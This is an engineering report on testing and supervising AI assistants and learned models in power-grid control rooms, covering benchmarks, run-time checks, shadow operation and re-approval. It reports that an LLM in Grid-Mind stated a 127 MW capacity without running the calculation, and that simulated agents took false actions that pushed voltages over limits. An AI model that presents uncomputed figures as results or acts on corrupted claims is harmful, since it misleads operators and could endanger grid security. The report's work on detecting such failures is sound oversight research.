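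*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, giving them search and calculation tools and a synthetic archive of 761 devices, with two years of hourly measurements and 24,939 documents. An answer counted as correct only if every field was right. When asked to re-apply a rule using the conditions in a fault report, GLM-5.3 got 96.7% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.9%. When the models had to compare several devices, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.7% right, and no other model exceeded 13.3%.

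The models often answered incorrectly even when they had found the evidence. On questions about how one device changed after an inspection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved 96% of the required evidence but answered only half the questions correctly. A utility therefore has to score retrieval and reasoning separately to know which one to fix. Because the archive concerns equipment condition rather than grid security, these results do not show how well the models would apply an N-1 rule.

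### Passing the plan to the simulator

An assistant can plan the right steps and still run the wrong study. *PFAgent* (2026), which describes an assistant for power-flow studies, lists requirements that include selecting the right case and preserving changes across a conversation. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to curtail 3 MW, then to open a line, and then to report the voltage. If the assistant reloads the original case before opening the line, the simulator still converges and returns a plausible voltage, but for a grid without the curtailment.

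*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) notes that the same number can come from the right study, from the model's memory or from a study of the wrong grid state, and that most benchmarks grade only the number. Because checking the final number is not enough, a team should also save the case that the simulator ran and compare it with a reference case, field by field, including switch positions, units and base values.

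Giving the model verified data removes some of these errors. Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 forty questions about which parts of a grid are connected. It answered 28 correctly when given only the question, and 39 when also given verified connection data.

### Claims with no calculation behind them

The clearest published example comes from *Grid-Mind* (2026), a system for assessing new grid connections that is separate from GridMind. The language model was asked for the largest load that one node of a 118-bus test grid could supply. It gave a figure of about 127 MW without running the capacity search, while the verified limit was 3.9 MW.

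The developers responded by sending such questions straight to the search program and by scanning answers for numbers with units that no tool had produced. The scan is useful, but it misses claims without numbers, such as "this node has plenty of spare capacity". Reviewers therefore have to sample complete answers and check that a logged calculation supports each statement about the grid.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar distinction into its scoring. It separates the dangerous contingencies that an agent reports from those it reports with evidence, and penalises false "safe" results. A hidden program recalculates the physics. This seems a better model for a utility's test than a single accuracy score, because an agent that guesses the right contingency in a test may guess wrongly later.

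### When the grader is wrong

Other benchmarks show much higher scores. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three commercial or open-source agents on 41 families of tasks, such as relay settings, dispatch and fault ride-through, and programs graded the answers by recalculating each result. Two agents met every hard constraint on all 41 newly generated tasks. Even if the tasks were a random sample of an operator's work, 41 passes would show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, at 95% confidence. The cases are also small, and none of the grading programs uses a full power-system simulator.

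The benchmark's most useful finding was an error in its own grading program. In one task, all three agents correctly identified the faulty line section, but the program marked them wrong because it had misplaced a fault indicator by one node. The reference solver contained the same error, so their results had always matched. Trashchenkov recommends treating any failure that every agent shares as a possible defect in the test. A utility that writes both its reference answers and its grading program from one piece of code runs the same risk, and should have an engineer work some cases by hand.

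### GridAnchor: checking claims against physics

*PS-HalluBench* and the other benchmarks rely on correct answers known in advance, which are not available during operation. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) therefore tests whether a program can recognise false claims using measurements and the physics of the grid.

Researchers simulated a rural feeder from SimBench, a public collection of test grids. The feeder has 97 nodes at 20 kV, batteries, and 45.7 MW of renewable generation that can be curtailed. Three learned agents work in a chain every 15 minutes. One forecasts load and generation, one estimates voltages, and a very small language model sets the batteries and curtailment. The researchers then corrupted some of the agents' messages with eight types of error, including invented values, wrong units, reversed signs, swapped nodes, old data presented as new, slow drifts, and explanations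 that contradict the proposed action.

GridAnchor calculates how far each claim differs from the measurements and from a linear model of the feeder. A neural network turns these differences into scores, and conformal prediction sets the alarm level. When it flags a claim, GridAnchor replaces the suspect data and runs the later agents again. If the proposed action still looks wrong, an optimisation program finds the smallest change that keeps voltages within limits.

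With the alarm set to flag 1% of sound messages, GridAnchor caught 81.4% of the false ones. The best of six simpler detectors caught 77.4%. A version of one detector that compared each message with repeated answers from several models, and also had information on which deviations counted as errors, caught 86.2%. GridAnchor performed best on voltage estimates and proposed actions, which physics constrains tightly.

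It mostly missed old but internally consistent data, and it flagged only 26.9% of the load forecaster's own errors. A wrong forecast for one node barely changes the measurements available at that moment. Scores for slow drifts ranged from 0.116 to 0.902 across three training runs of the same design, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A voltage estimate counts as a false claim only if it is wrong by more than 0.01 per unit, so an estimate of 1.045 for a true voltage of 1.054 would pass even though it misses a violation.

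The team also let the agents control the simulated feeder in three runs of the same 16 test days. Without protection, the agents carried out an average of 38 false actions per run, and about 1 in 1,400 voltage values fell outside the limits. In the worst case, a unit error by the language model pushed the voltage at seven nodes above the 1.05 limit, to as much as 1.067. With GridAnchor, the agents carried out no false actions and all voltages stayed within the limits. Two simpler detectors did almost as well with the same correction steps, so much of the benefit probably comes from the correction rather than the detection.

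Sixteen days without a violation show only that fewer than about 17% of days would have one, at 95% confidence. Bahi and Masrur also point out that all results come from simulation, that they created the errors artificially, and that a large language model may fail differently. Their agents exchange numbers, so the study provides little evidence about errors such as misquoting a grid-code clause.

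### Repeated runs, reworded questions and frozen versions

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), from materials science, reports that identical prompts produced results ranging from a flawless simulation to an error that was not visible in the output. An assistant that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will probably pass a single test, but has only a 36% chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Chowdhury and colleagues took one answer per question, and Trashchenkov ran each configuration once, so neither measured this variation.

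Turning off the model's randomness would make its answers more repeatable but no less sensitive to wording. The team should therefore ask each question in several ways, including with the abbreviations that staff use on shift and with a false assumption built in. It should report the result for the worst wording as well as the average.

Repeated answers, like consecutive grid snapshots, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Asking 60 questions in five wordings, with ten runs of each wording, produces 3,000 answers but tests only 60 situations. Even if every answer is correct, the assistant could still be wrong in nearly 5% of such situations.

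Each test result applies only to the configuration tested. Trashchenkov ran the same models in two different harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its task and carries out its tool calls), and GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one and 0.44 in the other. The utility should therefore freeze and record the model version, instructions, harness, search settings, document library and solver version before testing. If the vendor updates the model, the result is no longer valid.

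### What PNNL is testing

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) plans tests with Amazon Web Services that should come closer to control-room conditions. According to AZoM, the tests involve neuro-symbolic systems, which combine learned models with explicit knowledge such as the physics of power flow. Possible uses include deciding where to shut off power during wildfires, keeping it on during a hurricane, and responding to a cyber or physical attack.

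The announcement contains no results or pass marks. One aim is to sort incoming data so that operators see what matters, so tests should measure omissions. A summary that listed 15 of PJM's 16 transmission outages during the 2022 derecho would have read as well as a complete one. A laboratory can replay such an event, count the critical alarms each summary omits, and compare operators' decisions with and without the assistant.

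### Whether a power-flow check makes an assistant safe

Rojas and colleagues argue that a language model should never be the source of a number. Instead, a trusted program should calculate it, and a separate check should confirm that the result respects the limits and that the answer reports it correctly. If the check fails, the assistant must report the failure instead of giving a number. Under this rule, Grid-Mind's 127 MW would not have reached anyone. The GridAnchor experiment also offers some support for checking every output. A filter that corrected every proposed action, without trying to detect false messages, prevented all voltage violations, as GridAnchor did, but it curtailed 50.0 MWh of renewable energy instead of 32.7 MWh.

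However, a power flow checks only the grid state, outages and limits that someone gives it. In the three-line example, an engineer might ask the assistant whether the transfer can rise to 500 MW. If the assistant runs one power flow with every line in service, the check passes, although losing line 1 would overload line 3. Similarly, GridAnchor's correction step includes limits for voltages, batteries and curtailment but none for line loading.

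A sound calculation can also give wrong results if its inputs are wrong. Bahi and Masrur first set their voltage safety margin using clean estimates, but it covered the actual error in only 33% of the corrected steps during calibration, so they had to make it almost four times as wide. Nearly all the error came from the voltage estimates fed into the calculation rather than from the linear model.

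The objection is much weaker if the assistant cannot choose what the check covers. For every proposed action, the operator's own software should take the current operating point from the state estimator and apply the full contingency list and current ratings. It would then find the overload on line 3 however the engineer had phrased the question. For the limits the software includes, an action proposed by the assistant would be checked about as well as one proposed by a person.

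That protection covers only proposals. If the assistant wrongly replies that the voltage of 1.062 needs no action, the software has nothing to check, and the violation continues until someone notices it through the regular assessment or an alarm.

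## Trial operation, run-time checks and re-approval

A model can pass every test described so far without receiving live data or having anyone act on its output. A utility can introduce both gradually. It first runs the model on a replay of past events, then on live data without anyone acting on the output (shadow operation). Next, the model gives advice that an engineer must confirm, and finally it takes limited automatic action. Each stage needs its own evidence and a stop rule, set in advance, that specifies which results send the model back.

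### Four stages of release

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | The model flags every recorded violation, using only data available at the time | A missed violation that nobody can explain |
| Shadow operation | Outputs arrive on time and agree with the reference simulator on a random sample | A missed violation, or more late outputs than the role statement allows |
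| Advice with mandatory confirmation | Engineers catch planted errors in the training simulator as often as the pass mark assumes | A confirmed action that breaks a limit, or signs that engineers confirm without checking |
| Limited automatic action | Run-time checks and the manual override work in drills | Any action outside the permitted range, or an override that fails |

In a replay, the team feeds the model the measurements from a past storm or outage in the order in which they arrived, including the late and faulty ones. A cleaned-up archive makes the test too easy. Suppose the rating of line 3 fell from 150 MW to 130 MW at 14:00, but the control room did not receive the new value until 14:20. The archive may show 130 MW from 14:00 onward, whereas a live model would have used the old rating for twenty minutes and labelled a 420 MW transfer safe.

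Replays work less well for switching agents. Once the agent chooses a different action from the one the operators took, the rest of the recording no longer shows the grid state the agent would face, so the team has to continue the event in a simulator. Shadow operation has the same problem, so it mostly tests the first decision in a sequence.

The team can derive a stop rule from the pass mark. Ninety days of half-hourly assessments on the three-line grid include about 86 violations. If the pass mark is 1 miss in 3,500 violations and the model just meets it, the chance of any miss among the 86 is 2.4%, so a single miss is a good reason to stop. With a pass mark of 1 in 350, the chance of at least one miss is 22% and the chance of two or more is about 2.5%, so the team could reasonably wait for a second miss before stopping.

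At the advice stage, operators should have to check an action before confirming it. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which the operator receives a ranked list of switching actions, can test each one in a load-flow simulation, and then selects one. A utility could make the test compulsory by disabling the "accept" button until the simulation has finished. It should also log how long operators take to confirm each recommendation, because 200 acceptances in a row within five seconds each would provide very little evidence.

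At first, the utility could let the model act automatically only to lower the transfer. A wrong reduction costs money because city B has to run more expensive generators, but it cannot overload the three lines. Later, the utility could let the model raise the transfer by up to 10 MW at a time, with a separate program enforcing a ceiling of 440 MW. After any outage, that program must also withdraw the model's permission to raise the transfer, since the secure limit drops to 150 MW when line 1 trips.

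### What ninety days of shadow operation can show

Shadow operation is good at exposing everyday faults, such as missing measurements, wrong units and late results. A data fault that occurs once a week will turn up about 13 times in 90 days.

A 90-day trial is much less useful for rare conditions. If the grid is under stress 0.1% of the time, only about two of the trial's 2,160 hours will be stressed, and both may fall on the same evening. If stress typically lasts three hours, the trial has nearly a 50% chance of containing none. Even ten years would provide only about 29 such episodes, and catching every one would show only that the miss rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence.

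The more common violations in the three-line example also provide little evidence about the miss rate. Catching all 86 would support a miss rate below 1 in 29 if they were independent. If they came in three-hour stretches, they would count as only about 14 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1 in 5. A trial that runs from March to May also includes no summer heat wave.

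A team can learn more from the same 90 days by creating stressed cases from live ones. Every half-hour, a program could take the current operating point, raise the transfer in the reference simulator until a limit is breached, and give the model one case just below that limit and one just above it. That yields 4,320 pairs with real switch positions and measurements. Many will be nearly identical, and cases scaled up from a mild day still lack the sensor failures of a real storm, but the team would at least learn how the model behaves near the limit.

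Shadow data cannot show how the grid will change once people follow the model. When Manoharan switched to the cheaper dispatch method described earlier, the share of contingencies that broke a limit on the 300-bus grid rose from 30% to 61%, with the same loads. Shadow operation under the old method would have included few of the states that the new one created. The team therefore has to simulate the grid with the model in control before the advice stage, and keep checking afterward.

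### What utilities have reported

PJM's published trials mostly ended for organisational reasons. Walter and colleagues report that a volunteer team tested XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, for forecasting power exchange with neighbouring grids. The model performed exceptionally well on some interfaces, and PJM planned to put it into production. But nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it, so PJM ended the project.

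Another PJM team used anomaly detection to find unusual bids in a market for hedging congestion costs. When the market data changed, the team's dashboards became inaccurate or stopped working, and the volunteers maintaining them could not keep up with the repairs. The alerts were also hard to act on, because an unusual bid is not necessarily harmful.

A third project classified outage tickets to identify when new equipment was about to enter service. Each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM decided to leave this critical task to people. Before starting a trial, a utility should therefore ask for named maintenance staff and an agreed response to each alarm, as well as the accuracy figures.

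*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, used at the transmission operator TenneT, as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a control room. It offers operators several plans for preventing congestion over the next 24 hours. Steiner's *How Swissgrid is optimising the deployment of control energy* reports that Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has developed its own AI tool for deploying control energy. Swissgrid calls on this power when generation and consumption depart from their schedules.

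Topology optimisation seems to be at an earlier stage. A benchmarking report by NESO, the British system operator, found a handful of transmission operators starting to introduce machine learning for it. In most cases, a support team still runs the simulations and advises the control room. The report found no product that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale.

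Operators appear to have published almost nothing about how often their models miss violations in shadow operation. A utility can learn how to organise a trial from published accounts, but it will need its own data to decide whether a model passes.

### Checks on each action

A run-time check tests each output during operation, before anyone or anything acts on it. The times below are approximate, except for the 3 seconds for the power flows, which was measured.

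| Check | Time needed | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input familiar? | Milliseconds | Treat the input as unfamiliar |
| Full power flow on the proposed action, with contingencies | About 3 seconds for 268 contingencies on a 300-bus grid | Try another starting point, then reject the action |
| Correction to the nearest permitted action | Often under a second with linear limits, longer with AC limits and contingencies | Discard the proposal |
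| Fallback to the conventional tool | Seconds to many minutes, depending on the study | Use a safe action prepared in advance, or hand over to the engineer |

Operators already apply the power-flow check to their own ideas. They mostly explore options by hand and then confirm their decision in a simulation tool, according to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020). For a learned model, the utility's own software should start the check automatically, using the latest operating point and the full contingency list. At 12 milliseconds per power flow, 5,000 contingencies would take a minute on one processor. A grid with that many components would be slower to solve, but the work divides easily among processors.

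*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) lists current, voltage, short-circuit and dynamic-stability limits among those a switching action should satisfy. Its optimiser applies only a static security analysis, because checking every limit would take too long, and leaves further studies to the operators. Belgian operators aim to find a topology solution in under 30 minutes. A 20-minute search would leave the engineer ten minutes for any stability study and her own review.

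When a proposed action breaks a limit, a program can look for the nearest action that doesn't. For generator outputs, it solves:

minimise Σ(gᵢ − pᵢ)², subject to the operating limits

Here pᵢ is the output that the model proposed for generator i, and gᵢ is the corrected value. Suppose the model proposes 300 MW and 180 MW for two power stations in region A, a total of 480 MW, but the secure transfer is 450 MW. The nearest permitted outputs are 285 MW and 165 MW, and generators in B have to supply the other 30 MW. If the second station cannot run below 170 MW, the nearest permitted outputs are 280 MW and 170 MW. Neither pair of outputs is necessarily the cheapest. The program should run the full power flow again after the correction, because linear limits are approximate.

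This method doesn't suit switching, because a line can only be open or closed. An alternative is shielding, which restricts an agent to a set of safe actions that a program has calculated beforehand. The set is only reliable for the grid conditions the calculation covered.

The check that needs the least computation compares each input with the input domain. It can reject a topology that isn't on the permitted list, a rating outside the tested range or a measurement that is too old. But a strict check may reject so many inputs that the model is rarely used. In the Slovenian archive described earlier, a rule requiring an exact match with a stored topology would have rejected nearly all later states. Unfamiliar inputs also tend to arrive together, during storms, so the conventional tool must be able to handle all the rejected cases at once.

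The software needs a deadline for switching to the fallback. If the engineer has ten minutes, the conventional study takes four and reading the result takes two, the software must switch within the first four minutes. Starting both tools at the same time avoids this problem but uses more computing power. Staff also need regular practice without the model. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations.

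### When the check does not converge

The software must never count a power flow that fails to converge as a pass, because the failed run doesn't show that the action is safe. Rejecting every action with an unsolved contingency doesn't work either. On Manoharan's 300-bus grid, the power flow failed to converge for about 15 of 283 line outages at each operating point because those outages cut off part of the network, so this rule would have blocked every action, including good ones.

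The team can quickly check which nodes remain connected to identify outages that split the grid, and assess the lost load separately. For other failures, the program can start again from the last good solution or approach the proposed action in small steps. If neither works within the deadline, the action should be rejected.

Rejecting an action leaves the grid as it is, which may also be dangerous. Suppose line 1 trips while 450 MW is flowing. Line 3 is then at its 150 MW limit, and losing line 2 would put all 450 MW on line 3. If the model proposes a reduction and the check fails to converge, keeping the transfer at 450 MW is the worst choice. The utility should have a safe alternative prepared in advance, in this case a reduction to 150 MW.

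An optimisation program may also report that no permitted action exists. Unlike a failure to converge, this can mean that the available generators cannot bring the grid back within its limits. Someone may then have to decide whether to disconnect customers, so the software should alert the engineer immediately instead of trying again.

### Audited Selective Verification

Full checks become slow when a controller has to compare many possible actions. Checking 200 switching actions on the 300-bus grid takes ten minutes at 3 seconds each. Manoharan of EPRI proposed a shortcut called Audited Selective Verification in a July 2026 preprint. It skips many of the power flows and uses a random sample to put an upper bound on how many of the skipped contingencies would break a limit.

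For each operating point, the method works as follows:

1. A linear formula scores every contingency by its worst predicted overload. In the three-line example with a 500 MW transfer, the score for losing line 1 would be the 11% overload on line 3.
2. A program picks some contingencies at random, ignoring their scores, and runs a full AC power flow on each. This is the audit.
3. The program looks for the highest score below which it can safely skip contingencies. It starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it step by step, using the audit results to test each one.
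4. It runs a full power flow on every contingency above the final threshold and trusts the rest.

The test in step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound described earlier. Suppose there are 1,000 contingencies, and the operator accepts a violation rate of 5% among those skipped, with 90% confidence. The program audits 100 of the 1,000. When the audited cases are ranked by score from safest to least safe, the first 69 break no limits and the 70th, which ranks 700th overall, breaks one.

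If 5% of the skipped contingencies were violations, the probability of finding none in 69 audited cases would be 2.9%. This is below the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. The next violation brings the count to one in 70 audited cases. The probability of finding at most one is 12.9%, so the test fails. The program therefore sets the threshold just below the 700th contingency. It has already checked 69 of the 699 contingencies below the threshold and skips the other 630. Of the 301 above the threshold, it has already audited 31, so it checks the remaining 270. In total, it runs 370 power flows instead of 1,000.

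With at least 90% probability, no more than 5% of those 699 contingencies break a limit. All of the violations could be among the 630 unchecked contingencies, so the bound for that group is about 5.5%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the linear score, because if the score is poor, violations appear earlier in the audit and the program checks more cases. It also holds after grid conditions change, since every operating point gets a new audit.

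The minimum of 45 clean cases given earlier, for a 5% budget at 90% confidence, applies when the operator fixes the audit size in advance. In his experiments, Manoharan instead chooses the cheapest of eight audit sizes and divides the 10% chance of error among all eight. The same formula then gives a minimum of 86 clean cases.

Followed literally, the published procedure can stop before it has skipped anything. It starts with the strictest threshold, which may cover only one contingency, and an audit of one case can never pass the test. A working version has to start with a threshold that covers enough contingencies for a pass to be possible. The guarantee still holds if the team chooses this threshold from the scores alone, before it sees any audit results.

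### Results on the 1,354-bus grid

Manoharan compared several screens on a 1,354-bus grid under changed conditions. The budget was 15%, again at 90% confidence.

| Screen | Skipped contingencies that broke a limit | Share of full power flows run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear screen | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear screen with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
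| Highest scores checked first, with the same workload as the audited method | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited method | 1.1% | 47% |

About 34% of all contingencies on this grid broke a limit, so the ones the ordinary screen skipped were about as dangerous as a random selection. The audited method, the only one that gives a guarantee, reduced the share of skipped contingencies that broke a limit to 1.1%, but it ran 47 times as many power flows as the ordinary screen. Checking the highest scores with that same workload reduced the share to 6.8%. The further drop to 1.1% probably comes from doing more checks at stressed operating points and fewer at calm ones.

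The savings on this grid are uncertain. One table reports that the method ran 23% of the full power flows, while two others give 47% for the same grid and budget. The second figure seems more likely, because the first would mean a saving of 77%, which is outside the abstract's range of 29% to 75%. The paper also attributes the changed conditions to a new controller in one place and to higher loads in another.

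The clearer test of a new controller used the 300-bus grid and the cheaper dispatch method described above. In that test, 4.3% of the trusted contingencies broke a limit, but the method had to run 84% of the power flows. Manoharan has not yet tested it with a learned controller.

### A violation budget is weaker than N-1 security

A 5% violation budget on 1,000 skipped contingencies permits 50 violations, but N-1 security permits none. Any one of those 50 could black out city B. The budget also counts every violation equally, however severe.

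The savings shrink quickly under a stricter budget. At 1%, the method had to run every power flow on the 118-bus and 300-bus grids and 76% of them on the 1,354-bus grid. The guarantee also covers only thermal limits, so an outage that causes low voltage without overloading a line counts as safe.

Manoharan accepts these limitations. He presents the method as a way to prioritise work within a risk budget, and says it does not replace a full check where the rules require one. An operator can always check the most dangerous outages, or lower the budget until the method checks almost everything. He also thinks voltage limits would be straightforward to add in principle, since the audit already runs the full AC calculation.

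This reply is reasonable, and it suggests a sensible use for the audited method. A controller could use it to compare 200 switching actions, then run the full contingency list on the one that ranks best. Manoharan estimates that the method cuts the time per operating point on the 300-bus grid from 3 seconds to 0.8, so the comparison would take about 160 seconds and the final check another three, which is less than a third of the ten minutes. If the action failed the check, the controller could try the next one.

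### Watching for drift

A model that was accurate when the utility approved it can become less accurate as the grid changes. Walter and colleagues point out that this often happens gradually, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain the model or switch to a backup.

Waiting for missed violations is too slow a way to detect that a model has become less reliable. If its miss rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 350 violations to 1 in 35, and about 350 violations occurred each year, the first miss would take five weeks on average. Even then, someone would notice it only by running the reference simulator on the case the model missed.

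The size of the model's errors gives an earlier warning because every checked case provides a measurement. Suppose the errors in the predicted flow on line 3 have a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the model starts to predict 1 MW too low on average. The average of 100 independent errors has a standard error of 0.2 MW, so the 1 MW change would stand out. With one independent measurement every three hours, collecting 100 takes less than two weeks.

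A small bias in predictions can make a safety margin much less effective. An alarm at 145.5 MW for a limit of 150 MW leaves a margin of 4.5 MW. If predictions become 1 MW too low on average, the chance that a prediction is too low by more than the margin rises from 1.2% to 4.0%, assuming normally distributed errors.

The team should choose the cases for these comparisons at random, since checking only the model's alarms would never reveal a missed violation. It can also track the share of inputs that the software rejects as unfamiliar and how often engineers overrule the model. Neither measure requires a reference simulation, but either could change for harmless reasons. With Audited Selective Verification, a sudden rise in the share of power flows that the method has to run is another warning sign.

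Each measure needs one threshold that triggers an investigation and another that switches the utility to the conventional tool, and someone has to be available to respond. PJM's experience with its market dashboards shows how quickly monitoring can fail when it depends on volunteers.

### Approving the model again after a change

| Change | Main danger | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The new version misses cases that the old one caught | All tests and proofs, every saved counterexample, and a period of shadow operation |
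| New equipment or ratings | The old answers no longer match the grid | Near-limit tests with an updated reference simulator |
| New topology | The model is outside its input domain | Tests for that topology, with the conventional tool in use until it passes |
| Vendor update | The utility may not know what changed | All tests on a frozen copy of the new version |

Retraining produces a new function, even if the code and the average accuracy stay the same. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 10 of 3,500 violations, but have only two misses in common. The new version then misses eight violations that the old one caught. The team should compare the versions case by case and look at every new miss. The comparison should also include violations that nobody has used before, since developers may have adjusted the new version to pass the old tests.

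A change in the grid can make an unchanged model unsafe. Suppose engineers install a series capacitor that halves the reactance of line 3, from 0.2 to 0.1, without changing the line's rating. The three lines then share the power equally, so if line 1 trips, line 3 carries half the transfer. This lowers the secure limit from 450 MW to 300 MW, but a surrogate trained on the old grid would still label 440 MW safe. The reference simulator would also be wrong until someone updated its data, so engineers have to update both when they install new equipment.

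The utility should keep the previous version of the model ready in case the new one fails. That works after retraining, but may not after a change in the grid, because the previous version may be wrong too. In that case, the utility has to fall back on the conventional tool.

### What NERC's change control catches

NERC's cybersecurity standard *CIP-010-4* already requires North American utilities to control changes to computer systems that they have classed as having a high or medium impact on the bulk grid. Utilities must record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, installed applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document any change from that baseline and update the record within 30 days.

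Before making a change, the utility has to identify which security controls the change could affect, and afterward it has to verify that those controls still work. For high-impact systems, the utility also has to test the change before it goes live, where technically feasible, and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. None of these tests has to show that a model's answers are still correct.

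| Change | Does CIP-010-4 catch it? |
|---|---|
| New version of an installed application | Yes |
| New custom code around the model | Yes, as custom software |
| New parameters in the same program | Unclear, because the baseline list does not mention model parameters |
| Update to a model on a vendor's servers | Possibly not, if nothing changes on the utility's own systems |
| New line, rating or topology | No |

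The standard can still help against someone secretly replacing the model, provided that the utility includes the parameter file in its baseline.

The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, may cover fewer changes to models. It drops the baseline and requires authorisation only for changes that alter the behaviour of a security control, as the utility defines it. Its examples still include software updates, but a new parameter file that affects no security control may not need authorisation. FERC's order approving the new version, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), cites NERC's aim of moving "beyond a baseline-only configuration" to suit virtual machines, which operators can create, move and delete quickly. *CIP-010-5* becomes mandatory in 2028, but utilities can adopt it earlier.

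A utility needs a separate record for each model. The record should identify the training data, input domain, alarm level, reference simulator and test results. It should also include a cryptographic hash of the parameter file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The run-time software can then refuse to load a file whose hash is not on the approved list. It can also suspend the model when a new power line or rating appears in the grid database, until someone has reviewed the model.

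A utility cannot calculate the hash of a model that a vendor hosts, so its contract should require notice before every update, continued access to the old version during testing, and the right to refuse the new one. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the new standards, points out that utilities remain responsible for demonstrating compliance even when a third party performs the work. Running a small, fixed set of test questions every day can reveal some unannounced changes, but it could miss an update that alters only rare answers.

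## Dangerous behaviour that can pass the checks

A team can run every test described so far correctly and still approve a dangerous model, because several checks can rest on the same wrong assumption. For example, the power-flow check on a proposed action normally uses the same grid data as the simulator that labelled the test cases. Most of the evidence from real grids comes from incidents that involved no learned model, since few operators yet let such models influence their operating limits.

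| Failure | Main evidence | Learned model involved? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference simulator is wrong | Solar plants and data centres that disconnected unexpectedly | No | Recordings of real disturbances |
| The rules leave out the hazard | The Iberian blackout of 2025 | None reported | Simulating what happens beyond the limits, with the plants' actual settings |
| Sound components interact badly | Oscillations and simultaneous disconnections | None reported | Simulating neighbouring controllers together |
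| Engineers stop checking | Flight-simulator experiments | No, conventional automation | Planted errors during a normal workload |
| Inputs are false | Simulations and tests on data sets | Yes, in some | Measurements from an independent source |

### A simulator that is wrong in the same way as the model

If the reference simulator leaves something out, a surrogate trained on its labels leaves it out too, and the two agree in every test. A formal proof has the same weakness when it relies on the simulator's equations.

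Suppose a data centre in region A uses 100 MW, and the simulator treats this as a constant load. With 440 MW flowing to city B, the simulator predicts that losing line 1 would put 147 MW on line 3, just within its 150 MW rating. But the lightning strike that trips line 1 also makes the voltage dip briefly, and the data centre switches to its backup supply. If generators in A and B each cut their output by 50 MW to match the lower demand, the transfer rises to 490 MW and line 3 carries 163 MW. A surrogate could catch all 10,484 violations in its test set and still label this transfer safe.

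North American operators first met this problem on a large scale with solar plants. Solar output fell by about 1,100 MW after a fault near Odessa, Texas, in May 2021, and by about 1,700 MW in a similar event in June 2022. The plants' controls and protection reacted in ways that the operators' models largely failed to reproduce. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) called for validation of the system model, and *Odessa Disturbance Follow-Up* recommended comparing any abnormal performance with the models that the plant's owner supplied when the plant connected.

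Data centres now pose the same problem. NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that modelling tools could not predict how about 25,504 MW (77%) of it would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. A simulation showing that this load stays connected is therefore not good evidence that it will, although the finding doesn't mean that all of it would disconnect.

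EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes a fault on one 230 kV line that coincided with a drop of roughly 1,500 MW in data-centre demand. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that planning studies had not predicted such losses. In a set of slides, ERCOT (2025) reports that even shallow voltage dips make some loads drop, and that similar dips reduce demand by very different amounts. A team therefore can't correct the simulator by assuming that every data centre sheds a fixed share of its load, such as 30%.

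NERC's alert of 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, lists measures that would expose the error. Planners should collect each site's protection settings and model its computers separately from its cooling. Grid owners should install fault recorders, check the model against the site as built and, if possible, test it with voltages 10% above and below nominal. Planners should also add credible losses of computational load to their contingency lists. A learned screen's training data may not contain these new cases.

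The alert also says that repurposing a site, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should trigger a new review. The load may still be 100 MW, so an input check that tests only megawatts would not detect the change.

Operators must respond to the alert, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring its advice. Proposed binding standards would cover computational loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Ten sites of 45 MW each would fall below that threshold, although together they could drop 450 MW of load.

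NERC's MOD-033 standard already imposes a more general duty on planners to compare their system models with the grid's recorded behaviour. Versions in force before 2026 required this at least once every 24 months, including a simulation of a local disturbance if one had occurred. Texas RE, the NERC regional entity for Texas, lists MOD-033-3 among the standards FERC approved in February 2026. This new version comes from a project on validating models of systems with inverter-based plants.

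One comparison every two years finds errors slowly. If a hidden error affects the outcome of one disturbance in ten, there is a 59% chance that five comparisons over ten years will all miss it. A utility that uses a learned model should therefore compare every recorded disturbance with both the reference simulator and the model. If the model matches the simulator but neither matches the recording, retraining on more simulated cases will not help.

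### Correcting the simulator with another learned model

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory propose learning the simulator's error. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, keep the physics-based simulator and train a neural network to predict the difference between its result and the measured response:

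corrected response = simulated response + predicted error

They tested this on a 68-bus grid with 1,000 disturbances, each lasting ten seconds. They had no real grid to compare with, so they also simulated the "actual" grid, giving it less inertia and damping than the operator's model assumed. The best of three networks reduced the overall error by 88%. The typical frequency error fell from 0.065 to 0.012 Hz, and the voltage error from 0.0137 to 0.0014 per unit.

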